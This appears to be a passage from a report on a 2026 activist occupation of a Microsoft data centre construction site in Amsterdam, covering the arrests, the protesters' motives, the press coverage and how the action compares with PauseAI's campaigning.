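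Crowd estimates vary, partly because some count only the people who got inside. Walker's *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI* (2026) reported about 100 people on the site. Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray* reported hundreds in the whole action. Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) reported that about fifty supporters of another group, Fossielvrij ("Fossil Free"), stood outside the fence.

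That afternoon the police told everyone to leave, then arrested those who stayed, on suspicion of trespassing. They first estimated 150 to 200 arrests, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) reported that the final number was 218 and that everyone arrested was free by the next day. The police said activists had forced their way in, damaged the site and probably stolen from it. Anke Bakker, who leads the Party for the Animals on the city council and attended the support demonstration, was shocked by accounts of police violence and wanted to raise them with the mayor.

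The activists had at least two motives, according to Haász (2026) in *Aktivisták hatoltak be a Microsoft épülő adatközpontjának területére Amszterdamban*. They opposed the social and environmental harm of the AI boom, and Microsoft's services to the Israeli army and to ICE, the American immigration police. Geef Tegengas said that Microsoft and its competitors were building data centres to win the AI race and extend their control over people's data. The group also objected to the site's use of electricity and said the site would delay the construction of 30,000 homes, according to Turki (2026) in *Days of Action against data centers*. Many of the slogans inside the fence were about Palestine.

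No report of the action names PauseAI, and there is no evidence that it took part. The police named only Geef Tegengas and Fossielvrij. Individual PauseAI supporters could have been in the crowd, but breaking into a building site would have violated the movement's rules for protesters. The two kinds of activism are closer in London, where a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped set up Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in the February march. A group that coordinated protests against data centres also supported that march. There is no sign of a similar alliance in Amsterdam.

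The occupation was part of a European campaign, Stop Dirty Data Centres, whose organisers also call for a moratorium, in their case on building new large data centres until there is a democratic way to decide which ones are needed. This would do little to stop a superintelligence from being built, because American companies could still train models in the United States, which has more than four times the EU's data centre capacity, according to figures Turki cites. It would also delay data centres for ordinary uses of AI, which PauseAI does not want to restrict. PauseAI's proposed treaty would not affect a data centre in Amsterdam that only runs existing models.

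The occupation attracted far more press attention than anything PauseAI has done in the city. The public broadcaster NOS and the news site NU.nl reported on it, and the newspaper Het Parool ran a live blog. Abroad, the gaming site Kotaku covered it, as did the technology site Futurism, which published *Hundreds of Protestors Bust Into Construction Site to Stop Microsoft Data Center* (Wilkins, 2026) the same day. PauseAI's peaceful protest eleven months earlier has no known press report. The broken fence and the arrests explain much of the difference, but the activists also had a larger crowd and a specific building to oppose. But the publicity did not always convey their reasons. Hart van Nederland filed its story about the 218 arrests under "Crime" and did not explain why the activists opposed the data centre.
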